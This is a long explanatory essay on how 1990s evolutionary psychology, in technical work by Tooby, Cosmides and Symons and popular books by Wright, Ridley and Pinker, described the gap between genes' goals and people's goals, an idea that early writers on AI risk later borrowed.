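# Evolutionary Psychology Books of the 1990s and Early Writing on AI Risk: How the Gap Between Genes' Goals and People's Goals Was Passed On

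## Why people's goals differ from their genes' goals, and who first said so

Evolutionary psychology is a research programme, dating from the late 1980s, that explains the human mind as a set of adaptations, traits that exist because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they are useful now. In the 1990s it reached general readers through books such as Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal* (1994), Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997), Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), and Matt Ridley's *The Red Queen* (1993) and *The Origins of Virtue* (1996). One idea in these books later passed into early writing on AI risk. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, but the people it produced want food, sex, friends and children, and a great many of them use contraception. This report calls the difference between genes' goals and people's goals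 the goal gap.

Between about 1996 and 2009, a handful of writers began to publish on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, among them the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the computer scientists Steve Omohundro and J. Storrs Hall. They also pointed out that people's goals differ from their genes' goals, and later used this to argue that a machine may not end up with the goals its makers intended. They could have found the idea in the popular books, but biologists and anthropologists had worked it out earlier, in technical writing that anyone could also read.

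### Selection at the level of the gene

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* begins with the everyday picture of natural selection, a herd of deer. The faster deer escape more predators, leave more fawns and pass on their speed, so the herd gets faster. This is true, but each deer lives only once, while genes persist from one generation to the next. A gene that tends to make its carriers faster ends up in more fawns than other versions of the gene do, and after enough generations every fawn has it. On this view, selection changes the number of copies of each gene, and a deer's speed matters because it affects that number.

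Tooby and Cosmides (1992) explain in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that a gene can become more common in two ways. It can help the body it sits in to have offspring, or it can help that body's relatives to have offspring, since relatives are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene. Biologists call the combined measure of success through both routes inclusive fitness.

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the exchange rate between the two in 1964. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, give his rule as an inequality. A gene that disposes its carrier to help a relative can spread only if

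cost to the helper < benefit to the relative × relatedness

Costs and benefits are measured in expected offspring. Relatedness is the probability that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. For a full sibling it is one half, because if you got a particular copy from your mother, your brother had an even chance of getting that copy or her other one.

Suppose that if you help your brother, you have one fewer child and he raises three more. His three extra children times your relatedness of one half is 1.5, which is more than the one child you lose, so a gene for helping in such cases gains copies. If he raises only one extra child, the product is 0.5 and the gene loses copies. Counting copies directly gives the same answer in the first case. Your lost child would have carried the gene with probability one half, so the average loss is half a copy. Your brother has the gene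 with probability one half and passes it to each of his three extra children with probability one half, so the average gain is three quarters of a copy. A first cousin, whose relatedness to you is one eighth, would have to raise more than eight extra children in exchange for your one for the gene to gain.

A gene spreads if the behaviour it produces fits the inequality often enough. The animal doesn't calculate the inequality and needn't understand it, but it does need some way of telling who its relatives are. This is hard because kinship can't be seen directly. Cosmides and Tooby point out that species may do it in quite different ways, some by early exposure to nestmates and some by matching physical features.

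Genes are molecules and have no goals, so "genes' goals" is shorthand for the outcome that selection tends to produce. The phrase is harmless as long as everyone remembers that. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, observe that physicists similarly say a muon "wants to decay" and nobody is misled. The shorthand is riskier for behaviour, because animals do have goals, and a reader who hears that evolution "aims" at reproduction can easily conclude that the animal aims at it too. Tooby and Cosmides call this a "seductive error", and most of the literature on the goal gap is written to prevent it.

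### Williams on function, Dawkins on replicators

George Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, did much of the groundwork in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He is best known for arguing that selection acts far more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species. According to *George Christopher Williams* (Stearns, 2011), this argument fundamentally changed how biologists think about adaptation. The science website Edge credits him with being the first to stress the gene as the thing selection acts on, a decade before the better-known Richard Dawkins.

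Williams's strictness about the word "function" matters just as much for the goal gap. He held that adaptation is "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily", a line that *Adaptation*, a chapter in a Cambridge companion to the philosophy of biology, quotes from his table of contents. An effect can be useful without being what a trait is for. In *Foxes in the Show*, Dawkins retells Williams's example of a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow, which makes each trip easier. But the flattening is a by-product and not what fox paws are adapted for, since any fox's paws would flatten snow.

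In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, Williams complains that biologists have no sound, agreed method for answering the question "What is its function?", and he wants a better procedure than intuition. He examines the common habit of comparing organs with human artefacts, such as treating the mammalian oviduct as a device for conveying an egg to the uterus. The comparison is often useful, but it can mislead because people make artefacts with a purpose in mind, while evolution has no mind.

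He therefore severely criticized colleagues who credited evolution with foresight, for instance by supposing that species acquire traits to meet conditions far in the geological future. Tooby and Cosmides applied the same reasoning to the present. If selection cannot prepare a species for the future, it cannot have prepared people for the present, which was still the future when selection was shaping them. The human body's design reflects the conditions its ancestors lived in, so recent changes in those conditions had no part in shaping it.

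Ten years after Williams, Dawkins gave the gene's-eye view its vocabulary in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A replicator is anything that copies itself, or whose structure leads to copies, with occasional errors that persist in later copies. Genes are the replicators of life on Earth. Bodies are their "survival machines", temporary structures that exist because the replicators that happened to build them outlasted those that did not. Tooby and Cosmides, who cite Dawkins for the logic, remark that it would apply equally to self-reproducing robots or plasma vortices in the sun.

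Dawkins distinguishes the replicator, which persists but has no wants, from the survival machine, which lasts a few decades and has many wants if it has a nervous system. This distinction leaves room for people's goals to differ from their genes' goals, because nothing guarantees that what a survival machine wants will match what helps its genes spread. The machine's existence does suggest that the two matched fairly well at some point.

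### The quarrel over counting children

By the 1980s some anthropologists and behavioural ecologists were applying Darwin's theory directly to living people. They recorded what people in a society did, counted their offspring, and asked whether the behaviour raised reproductive success. Robin Dunbar, one of them, suggested in 1988 that a single rule underlies the variety of social life, something like "maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity".

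In particular, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologists John Tooby and Donald Symons objected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the modern field to their association. Cosmides and Tooby came from Harvard and joined Symons at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, framed the objection as a distinction between an adaptation, which is a trait that exists because it solved some problem for ancestors, and an adaptive trait, which raises reproduction now. A trait can be one without being the other, and measuring its current effect on reproduction is a poor way to find out whether it is an adaptation. If fever evolved to fight infection, for example, the people with the highest fevers may well have fewer children than people who never had a fever, because the latter never fell ill. A researcher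 counting children would wrongly conclude that fever is harmful. Stepping out of the way of a truck surely does correlate with having descendants, but a researcher would study it by examining eyes and reflexes, not by counting descendants or looking for a brain mechanism specialized for trucks.

Symons's targets included prominent fieldwork by Napoleon Chagnon, who had reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. Symons did not dispute the figures, but he argued that they revealed nothing specific about the mind, because many psychological mechanisms could produce such a correlation and Chagnon had proposed none that the data could test.

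Symons also found support for his view in the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had recently taken up tobacco and cannabis. About half the men smoked. One observer knew of Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two, and walked home the same day to earn a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers ended up poorer, and poorer men had more trouble getting wives. Someone who expects people to maximize offspring must look for a hidden benefit. Symons saw no puzzle, because plants that act on the brain's chemistry in this way were new to the Efe and no theory predicts a benefit from smoking them.

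The other side had a serious point about method. Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that appealing to past advantages to explain present behaviour is very weak, and Paul Turke complained that nobody can observe the past. It is easy to make up a story about the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch in which most human evolution took place. Tooby and Cosmides answered that the difficulty of observing the past does not excuse a logical error. They added that the rival approach is just as loose, since with enough extra variables one can always show that some behaviour is advantageous today. Their point about logic holds, but the practical problem Turke raised remained.

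### Why selection installs mechanisms

Tooby and Cosmides set out the positive case in their 1992 chapter, starting with how selection works. Designs that cause more copies of themselves become common over many generations, and others disappear. This process runs on averages over a vast number of lives. A woman's decision one afternoon about whether to share meat with a cousin affects it only later, through how many descendants she leaves. Selection cannot "see" her situation, in their phrase, so it cannot adjust what she does that day.

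She does have a brain that afternoon, with mechanisms that earlier selection built. Cosmides and Tooby had already compared behaviour with digestion. Selection produces teeth, saliva and an acid-filled stomach rather than digestion itself, which happens when those parts work. Behaviour likewise happens when psychological mechanisms process the information they receive.

That information has to come through the senses, and no sense organ can detect how an act will affect one's gene copies three generations later. So a mechanism can respond only to cues that an ancestor could detect at the time, and that were correlated with reproductive success reliably enough, and for long enough, for selection to favor responding to them. Symons gives the example of male sexual attraction. Selection could build a detector for visible features that went with a woman's age in the past, but not for age itself.

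An evolved mechanism responds to its cue whether or not the cue still indicates what it once did. Tooby and Cosmides discuss a good example at length. Inbreeding produces sicker children, so ancestors who avoided sex with siblings left more descendants. Growing up together was the available cue that two people were siblings, and humans appear to have a mechanism that reduces sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first few years of life. In the kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. They were suitable partners, and avoiding one another brought no genetic benefit, but the mechanism still responded to the cue.

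The ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which such cues were useful. Tooby and Cosmides define it as a statistical composite of the past conditions that affected a given adaptation, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they mattered. They insist that it is not a place or period, such as the African savannah. Each adaptation has its own ancestral environment, so the eye's differs from that of language.

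The sentence people remember from the 1992 chapter, which Yudkowsky later quoted in a post on Read the Sequences, the site that collects his essays, is: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." A fitness-maximizer would choose whatever spreads its genes most, while an adaptation-executer runs the mechanisms it inherited. The chapter's example is a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. The right question is what mechanism makes salt taste good to her, and how that mechanism suited the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

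### Sugar, then and now

Sugar works the same way and has become the standard example. For foragers, a sweet taste mostly meant ripe fruit or honey, and so energy, which was often scarce. People who liked the taste ate more sweet food, and on average they survived better and left more descendants. Presumably a fairly simple mechanism spread, in which sweetness gives pleasure and pleasure leads people to eat more. There was little need for an upper limit, because fruit was seasonal and bees defended their honey.

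Factories can now make a drink that contains little besides sweetness and sell it cheaply on every street. The tongue responds as before, though sweetness no longer reliably indicates food worth the trouble of getting. *Adaptation Executors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the tongue maximized fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. *The Evolution of Human Behavior* repeats a remark by Cosmides, from a 1994 book by Allman, that a fast-food restaurant is "a little monument to the diet of our ancient ancestors".

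Selection cannot change a person's taste for sugar within one life, because genes are settled at conception. It could change the taste across generations, but it has had very little time to do so. Cosmides and Tooby put the hunter-gatherer share of the species' evolutionary history at over 99 per cent, and cheap refined sugar goes back perhaps eight or ten generations. For the taste to weaken, people with a weaker sweet tooth would also need to have more surviving children because of it and pass the trait on, but much of the damage from sugar comes in middle age or later, when most people have had their children. Symons adds that change should generally be slow because long, consistent selection for a trait tends to use up the heritable variation in it.

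Selection can still change a trait within a few thousand years if the advantage is large enough. Among herding peoples, it spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood after animals were domesticated, an exception that Tooby and Cosmides mention. The sweet tooth hasn't had that much time to change, and as far as anyone can tell, losing it wouldn't have brought a large enough advantage.

### A weak claim and a strong one

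The claim that people's goals differ from their genes' goals has a weak and a strong version, and people often argue for the weak one and then assert the strong one. The weak version is that minds pursue things that used to go with reproduction, such as sweet food, warmth and sex, and keep pursuing them when the connection fails. Sugar, the kibbutzim and contraception all support it. The strong version is that the evolved mind does not represent reproduction as a goal at all. Tooby and Cosmides hold both. They write that some evolved mechanisms probably do seek goals, like "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but that "surely none" has maximizing fitness as its goal. They think such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system.

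The words "surely" and "probably" make that claim less than certain. Symons supports the strong claim with a comparison he borrows from Turke, his opponent. He says a mind whose one rule was to maximize offspring would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which could not play. But real chess programs contain a test for checkmate alongside the code that finds good moves. The comparison therefore rules out a mind whose only rule is to reproduce, but reproduction could still be one goal among many.

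Two other considerations support the strong claim better. First, the effect of an act on a person's inclusive fitness becomes clear only decades later, if ever, which is too late for a learning mechanism to use. Second, "your fitness" is not a single quantity, so a mind told to maximize it would first have to settle which genes' fitness to maximize. Tooby and Cosmides note in a footnote that sexual reproduction gives different genes in one body different routes into the next generation. Genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, pass only from mothers to their children, so only daughters can pass them on further.

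Symons observes that most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they know they could have, since some couples much like themselves, on ordinary incomes, have very large families. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people even approximately maximize their reproduction. Defenders of that view, such as the biologist Richard Alexander, never said that people consciously strive for offspring. They said that behaviour tracks genetic interests more closely than one would have guessed. Symons concedes, on Tooby's prompting, that farming peoples cannot have behaved too badly by this standard, since there are so many more of them than there were foragers. That is consistent with the weak claim, because old cues can go on working quite well for a long time. The strong claim concerns only what selection built in, and people can take up other aims, so it allows that someone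 may decide to have ten children for reasons of religion or dynasty.

It is unclear who said it first. Alexander himself wrote in 1971 that humans, like their domesticated animals, now live in surroundings remarkably unlike those in which they evolved. That is the premise of the weak claim, though not quite the claim itself. For the strong claim, Tooby and Cosmides cite as predecessors several papers by Symons from 1987 on, their own 1987 paper, and a page by the anthropologist William Irons from 1983, the earliest of these. Someone they don't cite may have made the argument sooner, but it was at least nine years old when the famous sentence appeared in print.

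## What Robert Wright and Matt Ridley told general readers

Few people outside universities read Tooby and Cosmides's chapter, but far more read Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal*. Wright was a journalist with a bachelor's degree in public affairs who worked at The New Republic, an American political magazine. In an interview for C-SPAN's *The Moral Animal* (1995), he said he had taken two years' leave to write about a view of human nature that he believed was here to stay. He openly wanted to persuade readers, and Kaye's hostile review, *How Beastly Our Beatitudes?* (1995), quotes him calling the book "a sales pitch for a new science".

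Wright acknowledged the scientists whose ideas he presented. He told C-SPAN that the ideas went back to the 1960s and 1970s, and that in 1964, the year of Hamilton's rule, evolutionary theory became able to explain why siblings love one another. In a sentence from the book collected in Goodreads' *The Moral Animal Quotes*, he credits Richard Alexander and the biologist Robert Trivers with the proposal that we deceive ourselves to deceive others better. He quotes Tooby and Cosmides by name on the point most relevant to this report. In *Against Nature*, a long law-review essay, Wax (1996) calls Wright's synthesis of the science accurate and his account of inclusive fitness exceptionally clear.

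### Selection's arithmetic and people's feelings

Wright used hunger as his example for television viewers. One ancestor has a gene that makes him feel hungry, and another does not. The one who never feels hungry dies before he can have children, so everyone alive today descends from people who got hungry. People inherited the feeling because it helped their ancestors survive, even though nobody in the example works out that food helps genes.

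*Why Men Are Still Beasts*, a New Republic article probably by Wright himself, applies the same reasoning to sex. A woman can have perhaps twenty children in her life, while a man could in principle father hundreds in a year, so a woman's genes do better if she chooses carefully. The relevant question is whether a man's children are likely to survive and reproduce. But the woman "needn't actually ask herself this question". She just finds some men more attractive than others, since much of the relevant evolution took place before our ancestors were clever enough to ask much of anything.

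When the interviewer asked about Bill Clinton, Wright answered that powerful men seek sex with young women even though, with contraception, it need not lead to children. Men have this desire because, before contraception, status brought them sex and sex brought them children. This is the weak version of the goal gap, in which minds keep pursuing things that were once associated with reproduction.

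Wright goes further in *The Moral Animal*, turning from the species to the single person and warning that "we should not expect that person to chronically maximize fitness" (quoted by the blogger Lanke, 2026). One reason is the modern environment, which he has already stressed. Another is that environments are unpredictable, even the ones in which a species evolved. Flexible behaviour evolved for this reason, he says, but no amount of flexibility can master what is unpredictable. He then quotes Tooby and Cosmides, who say that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and tailor behaviour to it.

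The flexibility he has in mind works through early cues. On his account, everyone has the same emotional equipment, which he compares to a set of knobs. A developmental programme shared by the whole species adjusts the knobs as a child grows up, in response to cues about the child's society and the child's own strengths and weaknesses. In the ancestral environment, these cues indicated which way of behaving was most likely to spread genes. Suppose a boy is always at the bottom of the pecking order, and his mind settles on caution. That may work well on average for boys like him, but it won't help him if the men above him die in a fight when he is twenty.

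On Wright's argument, people's goals have always differed somewhat from their genes' goals, though examples like sugar and the pill can suggest that the difference is recent. A hunter-gatherer who followed his evolved inclinations exactly would often have missed the best course for his genes, because those inclinations reflected what had worked best on average.

Lanke, who had read other books on evolution, greeted the passage with "Hallelujah". He wrote that he had never before seen anyone say explicitly that people don't necessarily act with the conscious aim of passing on their genes. He is only one reader, but he learned about the goal gap from Wright, in a passage that named Tooby and Cosmides.

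Wright also describes the mismatch in a passage that Wax uses as the epigraph to her essay and cites to page 191. We "watch TV and drink beer", he writes, while feelings designed to propagate our genes in a small hunter-gatherer population push and pull us. He concludes that it's no wonder people often don't seem to pursue anything very successfully, whether happiness or inclusive fitness. An earlier passage, which a reader quotes from page 38 on the Goodreads page for *The Moral Animal*, mentions crowded subway platforms and suburban neighbours who never speak. Wright suspects that the difference between the world our minds evolved for and the one we live in causes much mental illness and a good deal of ordinary misery.

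### Effective, not happy

Wright says that "we are built to be effective animals, not happy ones", and that with any goal we chase, "the bliss is designed to evaporate shortly after we get there". Someone whose satisfaction from a meal, a seduction or a victory lasted for years would have little reason to try again, and would leave fewer descendants than someone whose satisfaction wore off by the next morning. So selection should favour people who expect a great deal from the next success and then stop enjoying it fairly soon.

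This claim is different from the goal gap, though Wright doesn't separate them. The goal gap is that people want things other than copies of their genes. Here he adds that people don't get what they want either, because they want lasting contentment and their minds don't provide it. One could be true without the other, since a species might not care about reproduction and still get lasting satisfaction from its food.

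His evidence for the addition is mostly the theory itself, along with the warnings of old religious teachers that appetite is never satisfied. Christopher Badcock, a sociologist at the University of London, doubted in Times Higher Education that Darwin would have agreed. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that in his judgement happiness decidedly prevails, and that sentient beings have generally been formed to enjoy it. He thought animals learn what is good for them through both suffering and pleasure, but more through pleasure.

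Kirkus Reviews (1994) misread Wright on this point, summarizing him as holding that natural selection fools us into thinking we will maximize our genetic legacy by pursuing what makes us happy. But hardly anyone thinks about a genetic legacy while pursuing happiness, and on Wright's account nobody needs to. By describing people as having their genes' goal but being mistaken about how to reach it, the review came close to the error that Tooby and Cosmides wrote their chapter to prevent.

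### Hidden motives and the puppeteer

Wright's discussion of unconscious motives is easy to misread in the same way. He describes the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga's experiments on patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. Experimenters flashed the word "nut" so that only the right half received it. The patient, whose speech depended on the left half, said he saw nothing, but his left hand, which the right half controls, picked a nut out of a box of objects. When experimenters sent the right half the command to walk, a man got up and walked. Asked where he was going, he said with apparent conviction that he was going to get a soda.

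Wright concludes from this that the conscious mind may be something like a press agent, which makes up respectable reasons for what the rest of the brain has already decided. He applies the idea to Darwin, whose life he uses as a test case throughout the book. In 1858 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an outline of natural selection, a theory Darwin had kept unpublished for about twenty years. Darwin asked some influential friends what to do, and they arranged for him to keep his standing as the theory's author. Wright sees Darwin's conduct as a cunning defence of status, whether Darwin knew it or not, though people have generally admired his generosity in the affair.

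The experiments do show that people sometimes invent reasons and believe them. They don't show what people's real reasons are outside the laboratory, let alone that the real reason is reproduction. Wright's own list of what our minds steadily pursue, in a passage quoted on Goodreads in Russian translation, consists of status, sex, effective alliances and investment in one's children. All of these helped genes spread, but spreading genes is not on the list. On a careful reading, he agrees with Tooby and Cosmides. A man may hide from himself that he wants status, but he has no deeper hidden wish to have more descendants than his neighbours.

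The image that readers remember, of people as puppets, makes this harder to see. Wright says that in sex and many other matters "we're all puppets", and that our best hope of partial freedom is "to try to decipher the logic of the puppeteer". He calls sensual pleasure the whip that natural selection uses to control us, and says selection has a "malicious sense of humor".

Genes help to build a brain, and the brain then deals with whatever turns up, which is what Wright's quotation from Tooby and Cosmides is about. Genes can't adjust a person's behavior as it happens, the way a puppeteer moves the strings during a performance. Contraception works because there is no puppeteer who wants more copies of itself and can make the couple throw the pills away.

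Badcock made this objection at the time. He wrote that genes are instructions for building and maintaining an organism, that they can't control it from moment to moment, and that the human genome contains no instruction that reads "Go forth and multiply". Steven Pinker later rejected the puppet image too.

Wright knew that he was speaking figuratively. He puts "wants" in quotation marks when he applies it to selection, and he calls selection both an ingenious craftsman and "an inanimate process, devoid of consciousness" in the same sentence. Lanke noticed the quotation marks and still wished that writers on evolution would stop using the word "design". Williams had criticized colleagues for crediting evolution with foresight, which the puppeteer metaphor also implies. But Williams sometimes used figurative language himself. *The Moral Animal by Robert Wright* (2016), a reader's list of quotations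 from the book, includes a passage in which Williams calls natural selection an enemy, worse than the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley had supposed, and says we urgently need to understand it.

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins hopes that people who understand their selfish genes may have the chance to "upset their designs". Wright takes a similar view. He finds it remarkable that natural selection, a process that favors selfishness, could produce an animal that discovered the process and rejected its values, and that Darwin, who discovered it first, rejected them at once. He also thinks the religious teachers who recommended indifference to pleasure were in effect calling for mutiny against our creator, natural selection.

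Kaye thought this incoherent, because a puppet cannot choose its own ideals. He complained that Wright spends hundreds of pages describing people as robots, puppets and machines, and credits natural selection with the ingenuity and reason he denies to them. The objection is a good one against the puppet image, but it has much less force against the theory behind the image. Kaye himself quotes an appendix on homosexuality in which Wright says that once natural selection has created a form of gratification, "that form can come to serve other functions". Kaye takes this as an admission that undoes the book, but it is better understood as another example of the gap between genes' goals and people's goals. If selection installs mechanisms but does not control how people then use them, people can use sympathy and reasoning for purposes that never helped a gene, without having to escape biology.

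Kaye makes a stronger case about which purposes to choose. Wright recommends a version of utilitarianism, the view that everyone's happiness counts equally, but natural selection gives us no reason to adopt it.

### How the book went over

Time's *To Our Readers* (1994) reported that a cover story based on Wright's book, published on 15 August, had drawn nearly 800 letters, many of them indignant. It was the fourth-largest response to any of the magazine's stories that year. The story was about whether people have a genetic predisposition to infidelity, so it probably gave many readers their first idea of Wright's argument, though adultery was only a small part of it. According to Goodreads' note on Wright, The New York Times named the book one of the ten best of the year. The Washington Examiner's *How Steven Pinker's Mind Works* describes it as a bestseller and as "overly glib".

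Specialists gave Wright's *The Moral Animal* mixed reviews. Badcock had objections but thought it by far the best and most complete single account of evolutionary psychology then available. Wax found parts of it incoherent and blamed most of the incoherence on the science it reported. Christianity Today's *My Genes Made Me Do It* warned that Christians would have to contend with the field, but recommended Wright's book as a good introduction that didn't dumb down the essential concepts.

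The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1997) criticised the method in *Evolution*. Wright had offered the sweet tooth as the classic case of an adaptation that has outlived its usefulness. Gould dismissed this as "pure guesswork", because Wright had no evidence from the brain of a mechanism for sweetness and no fossil evidence of what our ancestors ate. His objection is much like Turke's complaint that nobody can observe the past, and he applied it to the example that popular accounts of the goal gap rely on most.

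Wright had already outlined a reply on C-SPAN. He said that nobody can prove this kind of theory by having people look through a microscope, and that the human sciences have never worked that way. The evidence, he said, includes what is true in cultures around the world, what other species, especially our closest relatives, do, and what the theory of natural selection predicts.

This reply is strong in the case of sugar, which was one of Wright's safer claims for Gould to attack. Newborn babies like sweet tastes without being taught, and cats, which live on meat, can't taste sugar at all. We would expect both if a liking for sweetness evolved in animals that ate fruit. The reply is a much weaker defense of Wright's reading of Darwin and Wallace, which rests on one man's conduct in one episode. A man with no thought of status might also have asked his friends for advice.

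### Matt Ridley on sex and cooperation

Badcock wrote in his review that good books on evolution were coming out so often that even the keenest reader had trouble keeping up. Two of them were by Matt Ridley, a British journalist with a doctorate in zoology who had been science editor of The Economist. They draw on much the same science as Wright's book, especially Hamilton's work, but the goal gap is far less prominent in them.

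*The Red Queen* (1993) begins with the puzzle of why sex exists. A female who clones herself and raises two young has two daughters, four granddaughters and eight great-granddaughters. A female who reproduces sexually and also raises two young has, on average, one daughter and one son, so her female line stays at one per generation. Unless fathers help a great deal, clones ought to take over. Ridley favours Hamilton's answer, which is that parasites adapt to whatever genetic type is common. A population of clones is one common type, but sex reshuffles the genes in every generation, so the parasites have to start again. The title comes from the queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

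The book then moves on to human courtship, jealousy and beauty. Its conflicts of interest are mostly between men and women, or between genes in the same body. Ridley gives a chapter to conflicts between genes, including those in mitochondria, but says less about conflicts between a person and that person's genes. Early on he treats reproduction as the one thing human beings are designed for, and eating, thinking and staying alive as means to it. This is a claim about why people exist, and they could still want something else entirely, but a reader new to that distinction could easily miss it.

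*The Origins of Virtue* (1996) comes closer. Ridley asks how selfish genes could have produced animals that share, trade and keep promises. Part of his answer comes from the economist Robert Frank, who argued that emotions such as guilt act as guarantees. A woman who would feel terrible if she cheated a partner loses money each time she passes up a chance to cheat, but people learn to trust her and bring her their business, so she comes out ahead over a lifetime. This works only if she is sincere. If she were honest only when it benefited her, she would cheat whenever nobody was looking, and sooner or later others would find out.

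So she wants to be honest, and her genes benefit because she does. Ridley's version of the goal gap is more cheerful than Wright's. Wright tends to look for the advantage behind generous feelings, and says that affection is "a tool of hostility". Ridley is more willing to accept the feelings as sincere and attribute the selfishness to the genes. But he is mainly interested in how cooperation starts and lasts, and he ends with a case for trade, private property and smaller government. He seldom states in general terms that people's goals differ from their genes' goals, so anyone who got the idea from him had to work it out from examples like this one. No evidence has yet turned up that an early writer on AI risk got it from him.

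## What Steven Pinker and Daniel Dennett told general readers

Unlike Wright and Ridley, who were journalists explaining other people's science, Steven Pinker and Daniel Dennett were academics with positions of their own to defend. Pinker was a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, known for his work on how children learn language. Dennett was a philosopher at Tufts University who wrote mostly about the mind. Both held that thinking is a kind of computation and followed research on artificial intelligence, so they used programs and robots as comparisons as readily as Wright used puppets.

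The Wall Street Journal raved about Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), according to the American magazine Reason. Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) was a national bestseller and a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. Pinker stays closer than Dennett to what Tooby and Cosmides had written.

### The brain as a fitness-maximizer

Pinker put his case most briefly in *Against Nature*, an article in the science magazine Discover that has the same title as Wax's law-review essay. Some of its sentences also appear in his book, as Goodreads' *How the Mind Works Quotes* shows. The article opens with an old song about a childhood toy whose purpose the singer never learned. It then describes a customer in an antique shop who can't make sense of a device's springs and levers until someone explains that it takes the stones out of cherries. Pinker says that reverse engineering, or working out what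 a machine is for from how it is built, succeeds only if you have some idea of what the machine was meant to do.

Pinker says that until the 1950s many biologists misunderstood what bodies are for and worried about organs that seem to do their owners no good. A bee's barbed sting pulls the bee apart when it comes loose, and mammary glands take nutrients from a mother's blood to feed another animal. Both make sense if bodies exist to multiply the genes that built them. The worker bee dies, but copies of her genes for barbed stings are safe inside the queen. The milk feeds a child who is likely to carry the mother's genes for making milk.

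In the 1970s, sociobiology applied this reasoning to human behaviour. It is usually summarized as the view that the brain maximizes fitness and people try to pass on as many of their genes as they can. Pinker accepts the biology but calls this conclusion about people "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". He points out that people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. They watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate, and go without food to buy heroin. Some people in India, he adds, sell their blood to buy cinema tickets.

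Contraception, adoption and sperm banks are not equally good evidence that people don't aim to spread their genes. Contraception shows that people want sex without always wanting children, but many couples who use it mean to have children later, so a mind that wanted descendants among other things might behave in the same way. Adoption is stronger evidence, because adoptive parents get a child to love but no extra copies of their genes, and few of them seem to regard this as a failure. Sperm banks are stronger evidence still, because a man could spread his genes by donating, with little effort, and strangers would raise the children, yet few men donate. Pinker mentions a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen, and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners, and calls them "weirdos", though if people were fitness-maximizers, their behavior would make more sense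 than other men's.

One way to defend the theory is to look for a hidden benefit. Perhaps celibate people help to raise their nieces and nephews, or priests have many secret affairs. Pinker finds such explanations strained, but he also disagrees with critics who conclude that behaviour follows arbitrary cultural norms and has nothing to do with biology. He credits the solution to Symons, Tooby and Cosmides, whom he names as the founders of evolutionary psychology. They argue that the gene-centred theory, properly understood, doesn't predict that people will be fitness-maximizers.

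Pinker gives the same two reasons they do. Natural selection "is not a puppet master that pulls the strings of behavior directly", and genes can't pull the strings either, because they have no way to see the world or move a muscle. They can only help to build the mind, which generates behaviour. He compares brains that enjoy health, sex, friends and children to a lottery ticket for a place in the next generation, with odds that were good in the ancestral environment.

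The other reason is that the environment in which people evolved is gone. Before photography, people could see an attractive body only when a real one was nearby. Before films, they could watch only the emotional struggles of people they dealt with every day. Pinker thinks nobody needs to search for a hidden evolutionary advantage in pornography or films, any more than in junk food.

Pinker also corrects a reviewer, the linguist Derek Bickerton, who had objected to calling birds adulterers. Bickerton wrote that a bird mating outside its pair usually aims to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker replies that birds have had no sex education and don't plan families. They are trying to have sex, and the babies follow. Bickerton's mistake is easy to make because, as long as sex reliably leads to offspring, an animal that wants only sex behaves just like one that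 wants offspring. The pill broke that link for people and made the difference visible.

### Goals and subgoals

Symons, Tooby and Cosmides had said most of this before. Pinker added an explanation of the goal gap in terms of how a computer program pursues a goal. In a public debate with the biologist Steven Rose, published by Edge, Pinker said that beliefs and desires control behaviour, and genes don't. His example was Bill, who got on the bus because he wanted to visit his grandmother and knew that the bus went there. Nobody has to test Bill's DNA to find this out. Pinker said that desires work "in the same way as goal states in artificial intelligence programs". His later article *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) describes the mechanism, in which the system detects a difference between the present state of things and the goal state and acts to reduce it.

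On this view, you can't judge a creature's intelligence without knowing its goals. Pinker jokes in a passage from the book quoted on Goodreads that a toadstool would deserve a genius prize if its goal were to sit exactly where it is sitting. An account of the human mind therefore has to say what people's goals are and where they come from. *Against Nature* says that our goals are "subgoals of the ultimate goal of the genes", but immediately adds that our goals and the genes' goal are different.

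The word "subgoal" can mislead here. Suppose a program has the goal of getting its user to the station and sets the subgoal of finding the car keys. It keeps track of both, so if the car won't start, it gives up on the keys and orders a taxi. By contrast, the desire for sex is a subgoal only in the sense that its effect on gene copies explains why people have it. The genes' goal isn't represented anywhere in the person, so nothing cancels the desire when it stops leading to children. A couple on the pill still want sex, just as a traveller who only ever wanted to find the keys would keep looking for them after selling the car.

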